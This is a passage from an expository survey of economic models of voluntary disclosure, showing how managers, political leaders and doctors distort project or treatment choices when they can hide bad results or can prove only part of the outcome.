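| Second | 843.4 | 0 | 7/8 | 738 |
| Third | 868.5 | 171 | 4/5 | 729 |

In one of the equilibria, the agent chooses worse as its stake in the true result, α, rises from 5/24 to 1/3. It moves from the first project to the second, randomizing in between, and its payoff falls from 748 to 738. A higher α makes the first project more attractive because that project has the best average, so the agent keeps randomizing only if x̂ falls to offset this. A lower x̂ hurts the first project most because that project is the least likely to give the agent a high result to show. But x̂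 falls only if the observer expects the agent to choose the first project less often, so in this equilibrium the agent does choose it less often as α rises.

The drop is only slightly more than 1%, and over the same range of α the agent could also settle on the first project and earn 748. The example still shows that giving a manager a slightly larger stake in the true result does not necessarily improve her choice.

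### The cost of ignorance

R covers every set of projects, so it cannot show how much a particular kind of risk costs. Guttman and Meng get a more definite answer from a narrower model, the one in which a carmaker picks a technology and later decides how much to invest in it. Investing an amount I in a project with productivity x brings in

2√(xI) − I.

The best investment is I = x, which earns x. A manager who does not know x does best by investing the square of the average value of √x, which is also her expected cash flow. On average, she earns less than an informed manager by the variance of √x. Guttman and Meng call this difference the cost of ignorance.

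The risky project's productivity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6, and an uninformed manager invests 2.67. If productivity turns out to be 6, she has invested too little and earns 5.33 instead of 6. If it turns out to be 0, she loses the whole 2.67, whereas an informed manager would have invested nothing. Not knowing the productivity costs her 0.33 on average, compared with 0.03 for the safe project, whose productivity runs from 2 to 4.

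Investors value the firm without seeing how risky the project is or how large the investment is. The manager therefore weighs the cost of ignorance against the benefit of being able to hide bad news, and both are larger for the risky project.

This model always has exactly one equilibrium. The more investors expect the risky project, the less they pay for a silent firm. A lower price makes the option to stay silent less valuable, and the risky project loses more from this than the safe one. The manager's preference for risk therefore weakens steadily as investors expect it more, so only one expectation can match what she does. Ben-Porath and colleagues allow projects of any shape, and their three-project example has several equilibria for some values of α. Because Guttman and Meng's model has only one, they can trace how the manager's choice responds to pressure and to information.

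### Pressure and better information

Short-term pressure is the weight 1 − α that the manager puts on the share price. More pressure never makes her less likely to choose the risky project, so it never reduces the loss. A small increase in pressure can raise the loss sharply. With q = 1/2 and the two projects above, she always picks the safe one if α is above about 0.62 and always picks the risky one if it is below about 0.57. As α falls across that range, the loss rises from zero to 0.15, about 5% of the first best.

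Better information makes her more willing to take the risky project, but it also reduces the value lost when she takes it. If α is strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is zero when q is low, then rises and finally falls as q increases. The table shows the loss for the same two projects with α = 0.6.

| Evidence probability q | Project chosen | Average cash flow | Loss from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
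| 0.25 | Safe | 2.98 | 0 |
| 0.48 | Safe | 2.99 | 0 |
| 0.54 | Risky | 2.85 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | Risky | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | Risky | 2.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.96 | Risky | 2.99 | 0.01 |

As her chance of learning the productivity rises from 48% to 54%, she moves from the safe project to the risky one, and average cash flow drops even though she is better informed. It does not recover until that chance reaches about 96%. Guttman and Meng show that this kind of drop occurs only if the projects differ enough in risk. If their risks are similar, better information always raises average cash flow.

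R is also worst at a middling q, but in Ben-Porath and colleagues' model the loss disappears at high q because the gamble is no longer worth taking. In the carmaker's case, she keeps taking the risk, but it no longer destroys any value. With α = 0, she takes the risky project at every q, and the loss is largest when she is hardly ever informed.

The losses are also much smaller than one half. Under Guttman and Meng's formulas, the manager can lose at most a ninth of the first best, because that is the largest loss ignorance can cause when productivity is spread evenly and cannot be negative. Their result also requires the two projects to have similar average productivity, because if one is far more productive, she chooses it whatever the pressure. It requires diminishing returns to investment too, because with increasing returns the riskier project would earn more on average, and choosing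 it would not be a mistake.

### Paying too much to be informed

So far q has been fixed, but Guttman and Meng also let the manager raise it by privately spending money, for example on market research. They find that she spends too much whichever project she has chosen, as long as she puts some weight on the share price. Informed managers can hide low productivity by passing as uninformed, so investors overvalue informed managers on average and undervalue uninformed ones.

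When q = 1/2 and investors expect the risky project, they overvalue the average informed manager by 0.42 and undervalue an uninformed one by the same amount. Knowing the productivity raises expected cash flow by 0.33. But a manager with α = 0.5 also counts half of the 0.84 difference in mispricing, so being informed is worth about 0.75 to her, more than twice its value to the firm. Her incentive to overspend on information comes entirely from this mispricing, which cancels out across firms. She also buys more information if she has chosen the risky project, because she then gains more from investing the right amount and from being able to hide a bad result.

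## The pull toward projects whose results can be proved

In Guttman and Meng's model, the manager picks a project and then pays to raise her chance of having proof of its results. Often that chance depends on the project itself. A trial can measure a painkiller's effect within weeks but may need decades to show whether a drug prevents dementia. Ben-Porath and colleagues cover this case in a second version of their model, where there is no challenger and each project has its own probability of producing evidence.

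### The same results with more proof

Their sixth theorem compares two projects that have the same possible results, with the same probabilities, but differ in how likely they are to yield proof. If α is below 1, then in every equilibrium the agent never chooses the project that is less likely to yield proof.

To prove this, write the agent's expected payoff from a project with evidence probability q as

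αE(x) + (1 − α)[x̂ + q × E max(x − x̂, 0)].

The last term is the project's average excess above x̂, which is what the agent gains from being able to show good results. The two projects have the same E(x) and the same average excess, so they differ only in q. If they have any chance of a result above x̂, the more provable project is strictly better for the agent, who drops the other.

In the remaining case, x̂ is at least as high as the best result either project can produce. Proof is then useless, and the less provable project gives αE(x) + (1 − α)x̂. Since its results vary and never exceed x̂, their average is below x̂, and so is this payoff. But the agent's equilibrium payoff is at least x̂. It equals the observer's average belief, and that belief is never below x̂ because the agent only shows results at least that good. The agent therefore cannot be choosing the less provable project,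 since it gives less than the equilibrium payoff.

This last step requires α to be above 0, although Ben-Porath and colleagues state the theorem for every α below 1. Suppose α is 0 and a third project pays 10 for certain but never yields proof. If a manager picks that project nine times in ten, and otherwise picks the less provable of two lines that each pay 0 or 6, investors value every silent firm at 9.3. No result she could prove is higher than that, so she is indifferent among the projects and can go on choosing this way. The results also have to be uncertain. If two lines both pay 4 for certain, investors who expect either one will value a silent firm at 4, and proving the result won't raise that value.

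A manager chooses between two lines that each pay 0 or 6 with equal chance. She can prove the result of one a quarter of the time and of the other three quarters of the time. Her outcome weight α is 0.2. If investors expect her to choose the less provable line, they value a firm that discloses nothing at 2.57, and she earns 3 on average. If she secretly switched, she would earn 3.69, because she could show a 6 three times as often. Once investors expect the switch, they value such a firm at 1.20, and she earns 3 again.

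### When the provable line is worth less

Nothing is lost in that example, since both lines are worth 3. But the manager strictly prefers the more provable line, so she will still choose it if it is somewhat worse. Suppose the more provable line pays 0 or 5, an average of 2.5. If investors expect her to develop the better line, she earns 3 by doing so and 3.29 by switching to the worse one. If they expect the worse line, x̂ is 1, and she earns 2.5 by developing that line and 1.9 by switching to the better one. In the only equilibrium, she develops the worse line and loses a sixth of the first-best payoff.

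The gap can be wider. She develops the more provable line in every equilibrium if its high result is above about 4.29, a threshold at which the line is worth 2.14 on average. If the high result is between about 3.33 and 4.29, her choice depends on what investors expect. At the bottom of that range the line is worth 1.67, little more than half as much as the one she gives up.

### A certain 10 that nobody can prove

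Losses are most extreme when the best project never yields proof and a worse one always does. Ben-Porath and colleagues give a general method for constructing such cases. In the case it produces for α = 0.2, line A pays 10 for certain, but the manager can never prove this before the profits come in. Line B pays 0 or 6 with equal chance, and she can always prove the result.

Suppose investors expect B. A manager with a 6 publishes it, so investors conclude that a silent firm has a 0. If she secretly develops A, she has nothing to publish, and investors value her firm at 0 until the profits arrive. She earns

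0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.

With B she earns 3, so she stays with B, even though A is worth more than three times as much.

Now suppose investors expect A. They value a silent firm at 10. If she switches to B, she hides the result whether it is a 0 or a 6, and they still value her firm at 10. But the line is really worth 3 on average, so she earns

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.6.

With A she earns 10, so A is an equilibrium too. The two equilibria differ only in what silence is taken to mean, since the two lines, the available proof and the manager's stake in the profits are the same in both. The table shows what she would earn from each line for several values of the belief after silence.

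| Belief after silence x̂ | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.6 |

The manager prefers A whenever investors value a silent firm at more than 2.5. At exactly 2.5 there is a third equilibrium, in which she picks B with probability 6/7 and earns 4. Suppose 70 managers face this choice and 60 develop B. Half of those publish a 6, and the other 30 get a 0 and stay silent. The ten who develop A are also silent, so there are 40 silent firms worth 100 in total, or 2.5 each.

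That balance is delicate, because every manager would want to develop A if investors expected slightly more than one in seven to do so, and none would if investors expected slightly fewer. A single manager cannot change those expectations by developing A herself, because investors cannot tell her apart from a manager who is hiding a failure.

When every project always yielded proof, unraveling led managers to choose efficiently, but here it makes matters worse. Only B yields proof, and unraveling among managers with B drives the value of silence down to 0. Managers who develop A have no proof to disclose, so they receive that value too.

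The bad equilibrium persists even if B yields proof only three quarters of the time. Investors who expect B then value a silent firm at 1.20, so choosing A would earn the manager 2.96, just short of 3. The equilibrium disappears once B's probability of yielding proof falls below about 74%, because it is then likely enough that a silent manager has no evidence to disclose, rather than bad news to hide.

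### No guarantee beyond the agent's own stake

The seventh theorem generalizes this example. For any set of projects with non-negative results, the agent receives at least α times the first-best payoff, and in some cases it receives exactly that.

The first part is quick to prove. The agent could always switch to the first-best project. Even if the observer then held the worst possible belief, that the result is 0, the agent would still get α times the project's average result. Its equilibrium choice must therefore earn it at least that much.

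The limit is reached exactly if B pays 0 or 4 instead of 0 or 6. If investors expect B, the manager then earns 2 from either line, so she has no reason to leave B, and 2 is a fifth of the 10 she could have had. When every project was equally likely to yield proof, a manager with this outcome weight was guaranteed at least 72% of the first best. A manager who cares only about investors' belief was guaranteed half of the first best under equal provability, but is guaranteed nothing when provability is unequal.

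The guarantee improves quickly if the best project yields some proof of its own. The same argument then gives

payoff ≥ [α + (1 − α)q] × first best,

where q is the evidence probability of the first-best project. If the manager can prove A's result half the time, she is sure of at least 60% of the first best. In the example with B paying 0 or 6, even that much proof is unnecessary. If investors expect B and she develops A, she now earns 2 + 8q, which exceeds 3 once q is above one in eight. Beyond that point she develops A whatever investors expect. A rare chance to prove the better project can therefore remove the bad equilibrium altogether, although it would not help if investors disbelieved the proof.

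Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider an agent that can privately raise the probability that it will have evidence. If it loses nothing by doing so, the agent has every reason to raise that probability to 1, because it can still hide whatever it likes. An agent that could do this for every project would have no reason to avoid A. The loss arises because some projects are more likely to yield proof than others, whatever the agent does.

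### When the agent cannot withhold evidence

As the earlier case of forced disclosure showed, differences in provability do no harm by themselves. Suppose the law makes a manager choosing between A and B publish whatever evidence she obtains, and B yields evidence nine times in ten. If investors expect B, they value a silent firm at B's average of 3, because silence no longer depends on the result. She would earn 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 from A, so she would leave B. If she could still hide a 0, investors would value a silent firm at 0.55 and she would earn only 2.44 from A, so she would stay with B.

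If B always yields evidence, a manager with B would have to publish. Only a manager with A could then stay silent, so investors value a silent firm at 10.

For an agent with any stake in the true result, the evidence probability then affects how much it gains or loses by switching projects, but not whether it gains. Unequal provability distorts the choice only if the agent can also hide bad results, because that freedom makes silence suspicious.

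### Not a taste for risk

The manager in this example is drawn to B because its results can be proved, not because it is riskier than A. If A's certain 10 were replaced with a gamble that pays 0 or 20 with equal chance and never yields proof, every payoff in the example would stay the same, because the manager can't show any of A's results and only its average matters. She would still develop B if investors expected it, although A would now be much riskier than B. Similarly, the manager who chose a line paying 0 or 5 over one paying 0 or 6 gave up both risk and value to get proof.

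In the bad equilibrium, she gains nothing by hiding bad results, because x̂ is 0 and no result is lower than that. She is drawn to B because it lets her prove a result of 6.

B's uncertainty does matter in one way, because it gives investors a reason to distrust a firm that discloses nothing. If B paid 3 for certain and yielded proof nine times in ten, investors who expected the manager to choose B would value the firm at 3 even without disclosure, and the manager would switch to A.

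Investors' trust in silent managers also affects the two distortions in opposite ways. A higher x̂ makes risky projects more attractive, as before, but it makes provable projects less attractive, because fewer results exceed it and proof of a good result is worth less. In the founding example, the manager would not settle on G because investors who expected G thought too well of silence. In the bad equilibrium with A and B, she will not develop A because investors think too badly of silence. A firm that persuades investors to think better of silent managers may therefore correct one distortion and worsen the other.

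### Investing to have something to disclose

The difference in provability is even sharper when a firm that does not invest has nothing to disclose. Wen's *Voluntary Disclosure and Investment* (2013) models this case. The investment's cash flow is correlated with the firm's ongoing activities, as Guttman and Meng explain, and the firm can disclose that cash flow only if it invests. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, the firm may therefore make an unprofitable investment just to be able to disclose.

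The correlation can make a small investment informative about a much larger business. Suppose, using invented figures, that a manager knows her business is worth 100, while investors think it is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60. She cannot prove its value directly. A pilot project would lose 2, but its published results would show which value is correct. With α = 0.2, she earns 98 if she runs the pilot and publishes the results. If she does nothing, she earns 84 when investors expect no firm to run a pilot and so value hers at 80. She earns only 68 when they expect every firm worth 100 to run one and so value firms that publish nothing at 60.

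She runs the pilot in either case. The average value of strong and weak firms falls from 80 to 79, and investors' valuations fall with it. The loss on the pilot works like the fixed cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's model. She would again accept a larger loss when investors are suspicious. The most she would accept is 16 if they expect no pilots and 32 if they expect strong firms to run them.

Ben-Porath and colleagues describe Wen's effect as very different from the one they study, and Guttman and Meng call the link between investment and disclosure mechanical. But the example with A and B can produce a similar outcome without any ongoing business. Subtract 10 from every result, so that A means doing nothing and B is an investment that loses either 10 or 4. If investors cannot see whether the firm has invested but expect it to, they take silence to mean that it lost 10. The manager then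 earns −8 by doing nothing and −7 by investing, so she invests.

Delaney and Thijssen (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Disclosure on a Firm's Investment Policy*, find that the prospect of disclosure can also distort when a firm invests. In their model, a manager's pay depends on the share price, and he can disclose an investment's return only after investing. While he waits, he receives occasional signals about whether the market would welcome the news. If he starts out 50% confident that it would and each signal is right 60% of the time, three more good signals than bad would raise his confidence to 77%. A single good signal that is right 90% of the time would raise it to 90%.

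The manager invests earlier than a profit-maximising manager would if he expects good news to move the share price much more than bad news, and later if he expects the reverse. He may even invest in a venture with a negative expected value if the possible price rise is large enough and his signals are not very informative. When investors cannot see whether he has invested, Delaney and Thijssen assume that they draw no conclusion from silence. The distortion in that version therefore comes from the hope of a price rise, not from the suspicion that kept the manager on B.

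### Spending the budget on tests

The choice between value and proof can also arise within a single project. *Investment and information acquisition* (Migrow and Severinov, 2020) models an agent who wants an observer to approve a project and has a fixed budget to prepare it. Each unit of the budget buys either one more attempt to improve the project or one test whose result the agent can prove. Each attempt, including a free one at the start, is equally likely to give any return from 0 to 1, and the project's return is the highest of these. A test succeeds with a probability equal to the project's return. The observer can't see how the agent spent the budget or any tests the agent hides, and approves only if the expected return covers the project's cost.

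Suppose the budget is two units and the project costs 0.7. If the agent spends both units on improvements, the average return is 0.75, so the project is worth approving without any test. But improving the project also takes the agent a little effort, so the agent would not improve it if the observer approved without evidence.

The observer might instead ask for one successful test, hoping that the agent will spend one unit on improvement and one on testing, which would give the agent a two-thirds chance of approval. But testing an unimproved project twice gives the same chance of at least one success and saves the effort of improvement, so the agent would neglect the improvement. Anticipating this, the observer asks for two successes. The agent then spends the whole budget on tests and wins approval one time in three. Two successes raise the project's expected return to 0.75, but the agent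 could have reached that average every time by improving the project.

Improvements make successful tests more likely, but the agent spends too much on testing. Migrow and Severinov find that this problem gets worse as the project becomes more expensive. The observer needs stronger evidence before approving a more expensive project, so the agent moves more of its budget from improvement to tests. Migrow and Severinov suggest that a manager may test a new product too early, when further work on the technology would be more useful, because shareholders can see positive test results but not the work. A training charity may likewise spend too much of its budget on helping clients find jobs and too little on teaching them skills, because it can report the number of jobs found when it asks for more funding.

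## When only part of the outcome can be verified

A training charity produces skills and jobs, but it can prove the jobs far more easily. In the earlier models, each project had a single result, which the agent could prove either completely or not at all. If a project has several results and the agent can prove only some of them, the agent's choice also depends on which ones it can prove.

### Success on the harder issue

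Ben-Porath and colleagues consider a political leader whose policy affects both the economy and foreign affairs. Each issue ends in a success, worth 1, or a failure, worth 0, and success on one does not make success on the other more likely. For each issue separately, the leader obtains proof of the outcome with probability q. She shows voters any success she can prove and hides every failure.

If voters expect an issue to succeed with probability s, their belief after silence on that issue is

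x̂ = s(1 − q)/(1 − qs).

The top of the fraction is the chance of a success without proof, and the bottom is the chance of silence.

Suppose policy F succeeds on the economy with probability 0.8 and on foreign affairs with probability 0.2, while policy G has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Both produce one success on average. With q = 1/2, voters who expect G put the probability of success after silence at about 0.43 on the economy and 0.25 on foreign affairs. Proof of a success raises this probability to 1, an increase of about 0.57 on the economy and 0.75 on foreign affairs.

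If the leader secretly switched to F, her chance of success would rise by 0.2 on the economy and fall by 0.2 abroad. She can prove half of her successes, so she would gain 0.1 × 0.57 = 0.057 and lose 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, and she therefore stays with G. If voters expect F instead, their beliefs after silence are 0.67 on the economy and 0.11 abroad. She would then lose 0.033 and gain 0.089 by switching to G, so F is not an equilibrium.

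The same comparison works for any two policies with the same average number of successes. If F does better than G on the economy, it does worse abroad by the same amount, so the leader prefers the policy that does better on the issue where silence hurts her more. Her outcome weight α makes no difference as long as it is below 1, because the policies have the same average number of successes. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove in their eighth theorem that if one issue is harder under both policies, she always picks the policy with the better chance on that issue. They call this "hitting for the fences", after the baseball player who swings for a home run. The result holds even if one policy succeeds abroad only 1% of the time and the other only 2%.

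The leader loses nothing in this example, but she would also accept a slightly worse version of G. If G's chance of success abroad were 0.35, it would produce only 0.95 successes on average, but a leader who cared only about voters' beliefs would still choose it every time.

G is also the riskier policy. It succeeds on both issues or fails on both 24% of the time each, compared with 16% each for F, so the leader's preference for G might reflect the familiar preference for risk. We can separate the two effects by swapping G's chances, so that it succeeds on the economy with probability 0.4 and abroad with probability 0.6. The total number of successes is as uncertain as before, but neither issue is now the harder one under both policies. If voters expect G, silence on the economy hurts her more, and she prefers F. If they expect F, silence on foreign affairs hurts her more, and she prefers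 G.

She therefore picks at random, choosing F a quarter of the time. Each issue then succeeds half the time, and when she is silent on an issue, voters believe it succeeded with probability 1/3. An agent with a single result would never choose the less risky of two such projects, but this leader sometimes does because she can show a success on one issue while hiding a failure on the other, and voters judge her silence on each issue separately.

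The theorem covers only equilibria in which the leader shows every success she can prove and hides every failure. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider these the natural ones, but others may exist.

### Effort follows what others can measure

The leader is equally likely to have proof on either issue, but in many jobs some results are easy to measure and others almost impossible. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* what happens when an employer pays for the measurable ones. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of teaching the basic skills that the tests cover.

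In the model, a worker divides her attention among several tasks, and how burdensome she finds the work depends only on the total. Higher pay for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the incentive the employer should offer for the measurable one. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even when the employer can measure part of the work well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest.

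A school can decide not to pay for test scores, but investors can't ignore a firm's earnings in the same way, because they would pay too much for some shares. A manager who cares about the share price therefore has an incentive to raise earnings even if her contract doesn't include one.

### Investment that the manager cannot show

Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016) examine this incentive in *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*. They distinguish hard information, which others can verify, from soft information, which they cannot. A firm can credibly disclose its quarterly earnings, which are hard information, but not the skill of its staff or the satisfaction of its customers, which are soft.

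In the model, a firm is equally likely to be strong or weak. The manager of a strong firm decides how much of its new money to put into an intangible investment such as staff training, which raises the firm's long-run value but counts as an expense today. If she invests a share λ of the money, the firm has poor earnings with probability λ². A weak firm always has poor earnings, so investors who see poor earnings cannot tell whether the firm is weak or is a strong firm that is investing.

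The firm also has a reporting policy. The policy's precision is the probability that the report reveals the true earnings. Otherwise, investors learn nothing from the report.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a weak firm is worth 100, and a strong firm is worth 110 with no investment and 120 with full investment. The manager's outcome weight α is 1/3, and investors expect her to invest fully. If they see poor earnings, they value the firm at 110, halfway between 100 and 120. The model also includes a trader who knows which firms are strong, and whose trades reveal this half the time. A strong firm with poor earnings therefore sells for 115 on average, while one with good earnings sells for 120.

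Suppose the manager cuts the investment by one percentage point. The firm's long-run value falls by 0.1. She gives that value a weight of one third, so her payoff falls by 0.033. The cut also lowers her chance of poor earnings by about two percentage points. With a fully precise report, this raises the expected share price by 0.1 and her payoff by 0.067, so she makes the cut. If the report reveals earnings only half the time, the gain is 0.033, which only offsets the loss, so she has no reason to make the cut.

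In general, she invests everything if the precision is no higher than

X = [2α/(1 − α)] × I/(D + I),

where I is the value that full investment adds and D is the gap between strong and weak firms without it. Here both are 10, so X is 0.5. Above that level, she invests less as the report becomes more precise.

| Precision of the earnings report | Share invested | Value of a strong firm |
|---|---|---|
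| 0.50 or less | 100% | 120.0 |
| 0.60 | 74% | 117.4 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 115.6 |
| 0.90 | 46% | 114.6 |
| 1.00 | 41% | 114.1 |

If she could prove the firm's long-run value, she would invest everything, because the price would then match it. She would also invest everything if investors learned nothing about earnings. She underinvests only when investors can see earnings clearly but not the value the investment creates.

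The firm still has a reason to report precisely. Its first investor may later need cash and have to sell shares to traders who know more than he does. He expects to lose money on such a sale, so he demands a larger stake in return for his funds. Precise reports reduce that loss. The firm must therefore weigh cheaper funding against lost investment, and Edmans and colleagues find that it always chooses either full precision or the highest precision that still leads to full investment. A possible reason, based on the table, is that the first steps above 0.5 cause most of the lost investment, so a firm willing to take them may as well go all the way to 1.

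In this example the firm prefers a precision of 0.5, which gives strong and weak firms an average value of 110, compared with 107.1 under full precision. The extra secrecy would cost the investor less than 2, even if he had to sell every share in the firm. Edmans and colleagues predict that firms with middling investment opportunities will disclose least. A firm with poor opportunities loses little when its manager underinvests, and a manager with excellent opportunities invests no matter how much investors can see.

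### Why the firm cannot promise silence

The firm can choose a precision of 0.5 only if it can commit to it in advance. Usually the manager sees the earnings first and then decides how clearly to report them. She publishes good earnings in full, whatever policy the firm announced, and reports poor ones vaguely. Investors know this, so they take a vague report to mean poor earnings. The report is in effect fully precise, and she invests only 41% of the money.

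The unraveling argument applies here too, but it has the opposite effect on the manager's choice. When she could always prove the whole result, unraveling led her to pick the best project. Here it reveals only her earnings, so she protects them even if everything else suffers. The argument still requires investors to know that she has the figures, which is a reasonable assumption for quarterly earnings but less so for an internal customer survey that she may never have run.

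Edmans and colleagues conclude that a government could help by capping disclosure at X. It might limit what firms can put in official filings, ban disclosure at certain times, or audit disclosures so heavily that managers choose to say less. It might even leave managers some room to manipulate earnings, so that investors give less weight to good earnings. In a 2013 draft, Edmans and colleagues model the cap as a ban or a heavy audit that applies with some probability. The manager still discloses whenever she can, but she invests more because she may be unable to disclose.

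The cap has serious problems, several of which they acknowledge. The right level depends on the manager's outcome weight and the firm's opportunities, but regulators usually write one rule for everyone. With a cap of 0.5 and the other figures as before, a manager with an outcome weight of 1/4 would still invest only 56% of the money. A manager with a weight of 1/2 would have invested everything without a cap, so the cap would only make her firm's funding more expensive. Some firms would also prefer full disclosure despite the lost investment, because their investors are likely to sell large stakes at short notice.

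Regulators may also want to put all investors on an equal footing, in which case they will demand full disclosure, since that minimises the losses of those who know less. A regulator who cares only about total wealth will ignore those losses, because other traders gain what these investors lose, and will cap disclosure even at firms that would rather disclose everything. Letting managers manipulate earnings could also do harm that the model leaves out, since it assumes that no report is false.

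The milder conclusion, that requiring more hard information can reduce investment, is better supported. Edmans and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 80% of managers said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. They also cite a study of European firms that had to start reporting quarterly. These firms invested less, and their operating performance improved at first and then declined. American firms also invested less after they began to report more often. Google declined to give earnings forecasts when it went public, and Porsche refused to report quarterly, both arguing that such disclosures encourage short-term thinking. The European study is stronger evidence than these two examples because regulators imposed the change, while Google and Porsche chose their own policies and may have differed from other firms anyway. Rules on environmental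 and social reporting could have a similar effect if they cover only what firms can easily measure.

### Following the evidence that a court can see

The leader and the manager care about evidence of how things turned out. A decision-maker may also have to defend a choice with the evidence she had beforehand, and others may be able to verify only part of that evidence. *The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2023) studies someone who must choose between a risky project and a safe alternative, and may be punished if the project fails.

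A doctor is deciding whether to operate on a patient. The operation is worth 1 if it helps the patient and −1 if it does harm, and not operating is worth 0. She has a scan, which a court could later inspect, and her own examination, which it could not. An honest doctor wants to operate only if the operation is likely to help. A biased doctor gains 1 from any operation, perhaps because it pays well. After a harmful operation, the court looks at the scan and punishes the doctor if it thinks she is probably biased. A lawmaker sets the maximum punishment in advance.

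Suppose 69% of these operations would help, and the examination is right 75% of the time. For the range of scan accuracy considered here, the doctor should operate if either the scan or the examination supports it. If the scan supports operating, the court does not punish her. The difficulty arises when the scan does not, because an honest doctor should still operate if her examination supports it, but a biased doctor would like to operate whatever the examination shows.

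If the scan is right 70% of the time and only the examination is favourable, the operation has a 74% chance of helping. An honest doctor will operate as long as the punishment for failure is below 1.89. If both the scan and the examination are unfavourable, the chance of harm is 76%, and a punishment of 1.32 is enough to deter a biased doctor. Any punishment between these two levels deters the biased doctor without deterring the honest one. The table gives both levels for several scans. Its last column shows the average value of doctors' decisions if 55% of them are honest, the court punishes a doctor who is more likely biased than not, and the lawmaker sets the best maximum punishment.

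| Accuracy of the scan | Highest punishment an honest doctor will risk | Lowest punishment that deters a biased doctor | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.89 | 1.32 | 0.49 |
| 74% | 1.37 | 1.26 | 0.51 |
| 76% | 1.13 | 1.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| 85% | 0.19 | 1.13 | 0.55 |

Once the scan is more than 75% accurate, any punishment that deters biased doctors also deters honest ones. The lawmaker must either deter both or let everyone operate freely, and with these figures deterrence is better. Honest doctors then follow the scan even when their own examination disagrees with it. The average value of their decisions drops when the scan's accuracy passes 75% and does not recover until accuracy reaches about 80%.

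The drop occurs because a more accurate scan makes an unfavourable result worse news. A biased doctor minds this only because punishment becomes more likely, while an honest doctor also minds harming the patient. The largest punishment an honest doctor is willing to risk therefore falls faster than the smallest punishment that deters a biased doctor.

An honest doctor may ignore her examination even when it is more reliable than the scan. Suppose 60% of operations would help, the scan is right 70% of the time and the examination is right 75% of the time. If the scan is unfavourable and the examination favourable, the operation has a 66% chance of helping. She will operate only if the punishment she risks is at most 0.93, but deterring a biased doctor takes a punishment of 1.21.

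Better verifiable information does harm only around the 75% threshold. On either side of it, a more accurate scan improves decisions, and a nearly perfect one leaves the doctor with little need for her examination. Kuvalekar and colleagues accept that only data can show how often the fear of punishment outweighs the benefit of better information.

A more accurate examination, by contrast, never makes decisions worse in their main model. If the scan is 76% accurate and the examination improves from 75% to 80%, the largest punishment an honest doctor will risk rises from 1.13 to 1.84, while the punishment needed to deter a biased doctor falls from 1.24 to 1.18. The lawmaker can then once again set a punishment that deters only the biased doctor. But in a 2022 version, Kuvalekar and colleagues also consider a court that asks whether the doctor knew the operation was a bad idea, rather than whether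 she is biased. In that case, a better examination can make decisions worse.

Even when the lawmaker can separate the two doctors, deterrence is incomplete. If biased doctors never operated when both the scan and the examination were unfavourable, a failed operation would not suggest bias, and the court would stop punishing. In the example, biased doctors therefore still operate about 7% of the time when both are unfavourable. A lawmaker who could fix the punishment in advance, instead of leaving it to the court, would avoid this problem but not the drop at 75%.

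Letting the court punish doctors for not operating would not help either. Honest doctors are more cautious than biased ones, so a doctor who does not operate is, if anything, more likely to be honest. A court that wants to punish only biased doctors would therefore not punish her.

### Who controls what others see

In all three cases the decision-maker gives too much weight to what others can verify, but control over that evidence lies in different hands.

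| Decision-maker | Who controls disclosure | What others cannot see | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with two issues | The leader, separately for each issue | Failures, and successes she cannot prove | Favours the harder issue |
| Manager with soft information | The firm if it can commit, otherwise the manager | The long-run value of her investment | Invests too little |
| Doctor who fears blame | Nobody, since the court sees the scan automatically | Her own examination | Operates too rarely against the scan |

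The leader chooses the wrong policy because she can hide failures. If voters saw her failures as often as her successes, silence would no longer count against her on either issue, and she would pick the best policy. Requiring disclosure would not solve the manager's problem. She already reveals her earnings in effect, even if she doesn't publish them, so she would still invest 41% of the money if she had to publish them. She would benefit from being able to prove the investment's value or to commit credibly to keeping her earnings private.

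The doctor doesn't choose what to disclose, because Kuvalekar and colleagues assume that the court always sees the scan. But she can't show the court why she disagreed with the scan. Her fear of blame also makes her more cautious, whereas control over disclosure drew the leader to the riskier policy when one issue was harder under both policies.

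## Opponents who can reveal bad results

A political leader who hides a policy's failure may have an opponent who wants to reveal it. Ben-Porath and colleagues add such an opponent to their model, a challenger who wants voters to think as badly of the policy as possible. The leader still picks the policy in private. Before voters find out how it worked, the challenger obtains proof of the result with probability q2. He shows the proof if it would lower voters' opinion of the policy and hides it otherwise.

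Suppose the leader cares only about what voters believe, and only the challenger can obtain proof of a policy's value, which happens with probability q2 = 1/2. A cautious policy is worth 3 for certain, and a bold one is worth 0 or 8 with equal chance. If voters expect the cautious policy, they believe the value is 3 when nobody publishes proof. If the leader secretly switched to the bold policy, the challenger would prove that its value was 0 a quarter of the time and would never reveal an 8. Voters' average belief would fall to 2.25, so the leader stays with the cautious policy.

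If voters expect the bold policy, they treat a challenger's silence as good news, because the challenger may be hiding an 8. Out of 80 leaders with this policy, 40 succeed and 40 fail, and challengers expose 20 of the failures. The remaining 60 cases are worth 320 in total, or 5.33 each. A leader earns 4 on average with the bold policy, but she would earn 4.17 by switching to the cautious one, because voters would still credit her with 5.33 whenever the challenger had no proof. The only equilibrium is therefore the cautious policy, which gives her three quarters of the first best. The manager in the founding example also lost a quarter, but by gambling too much.

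### Why exposure makes the leader cautious

With only the challenger able to publish, the leader's expected payoff from a policy is

αE(x) + (1 − α)[(1 − q2)x̂ + q2E min(x, x̂)].

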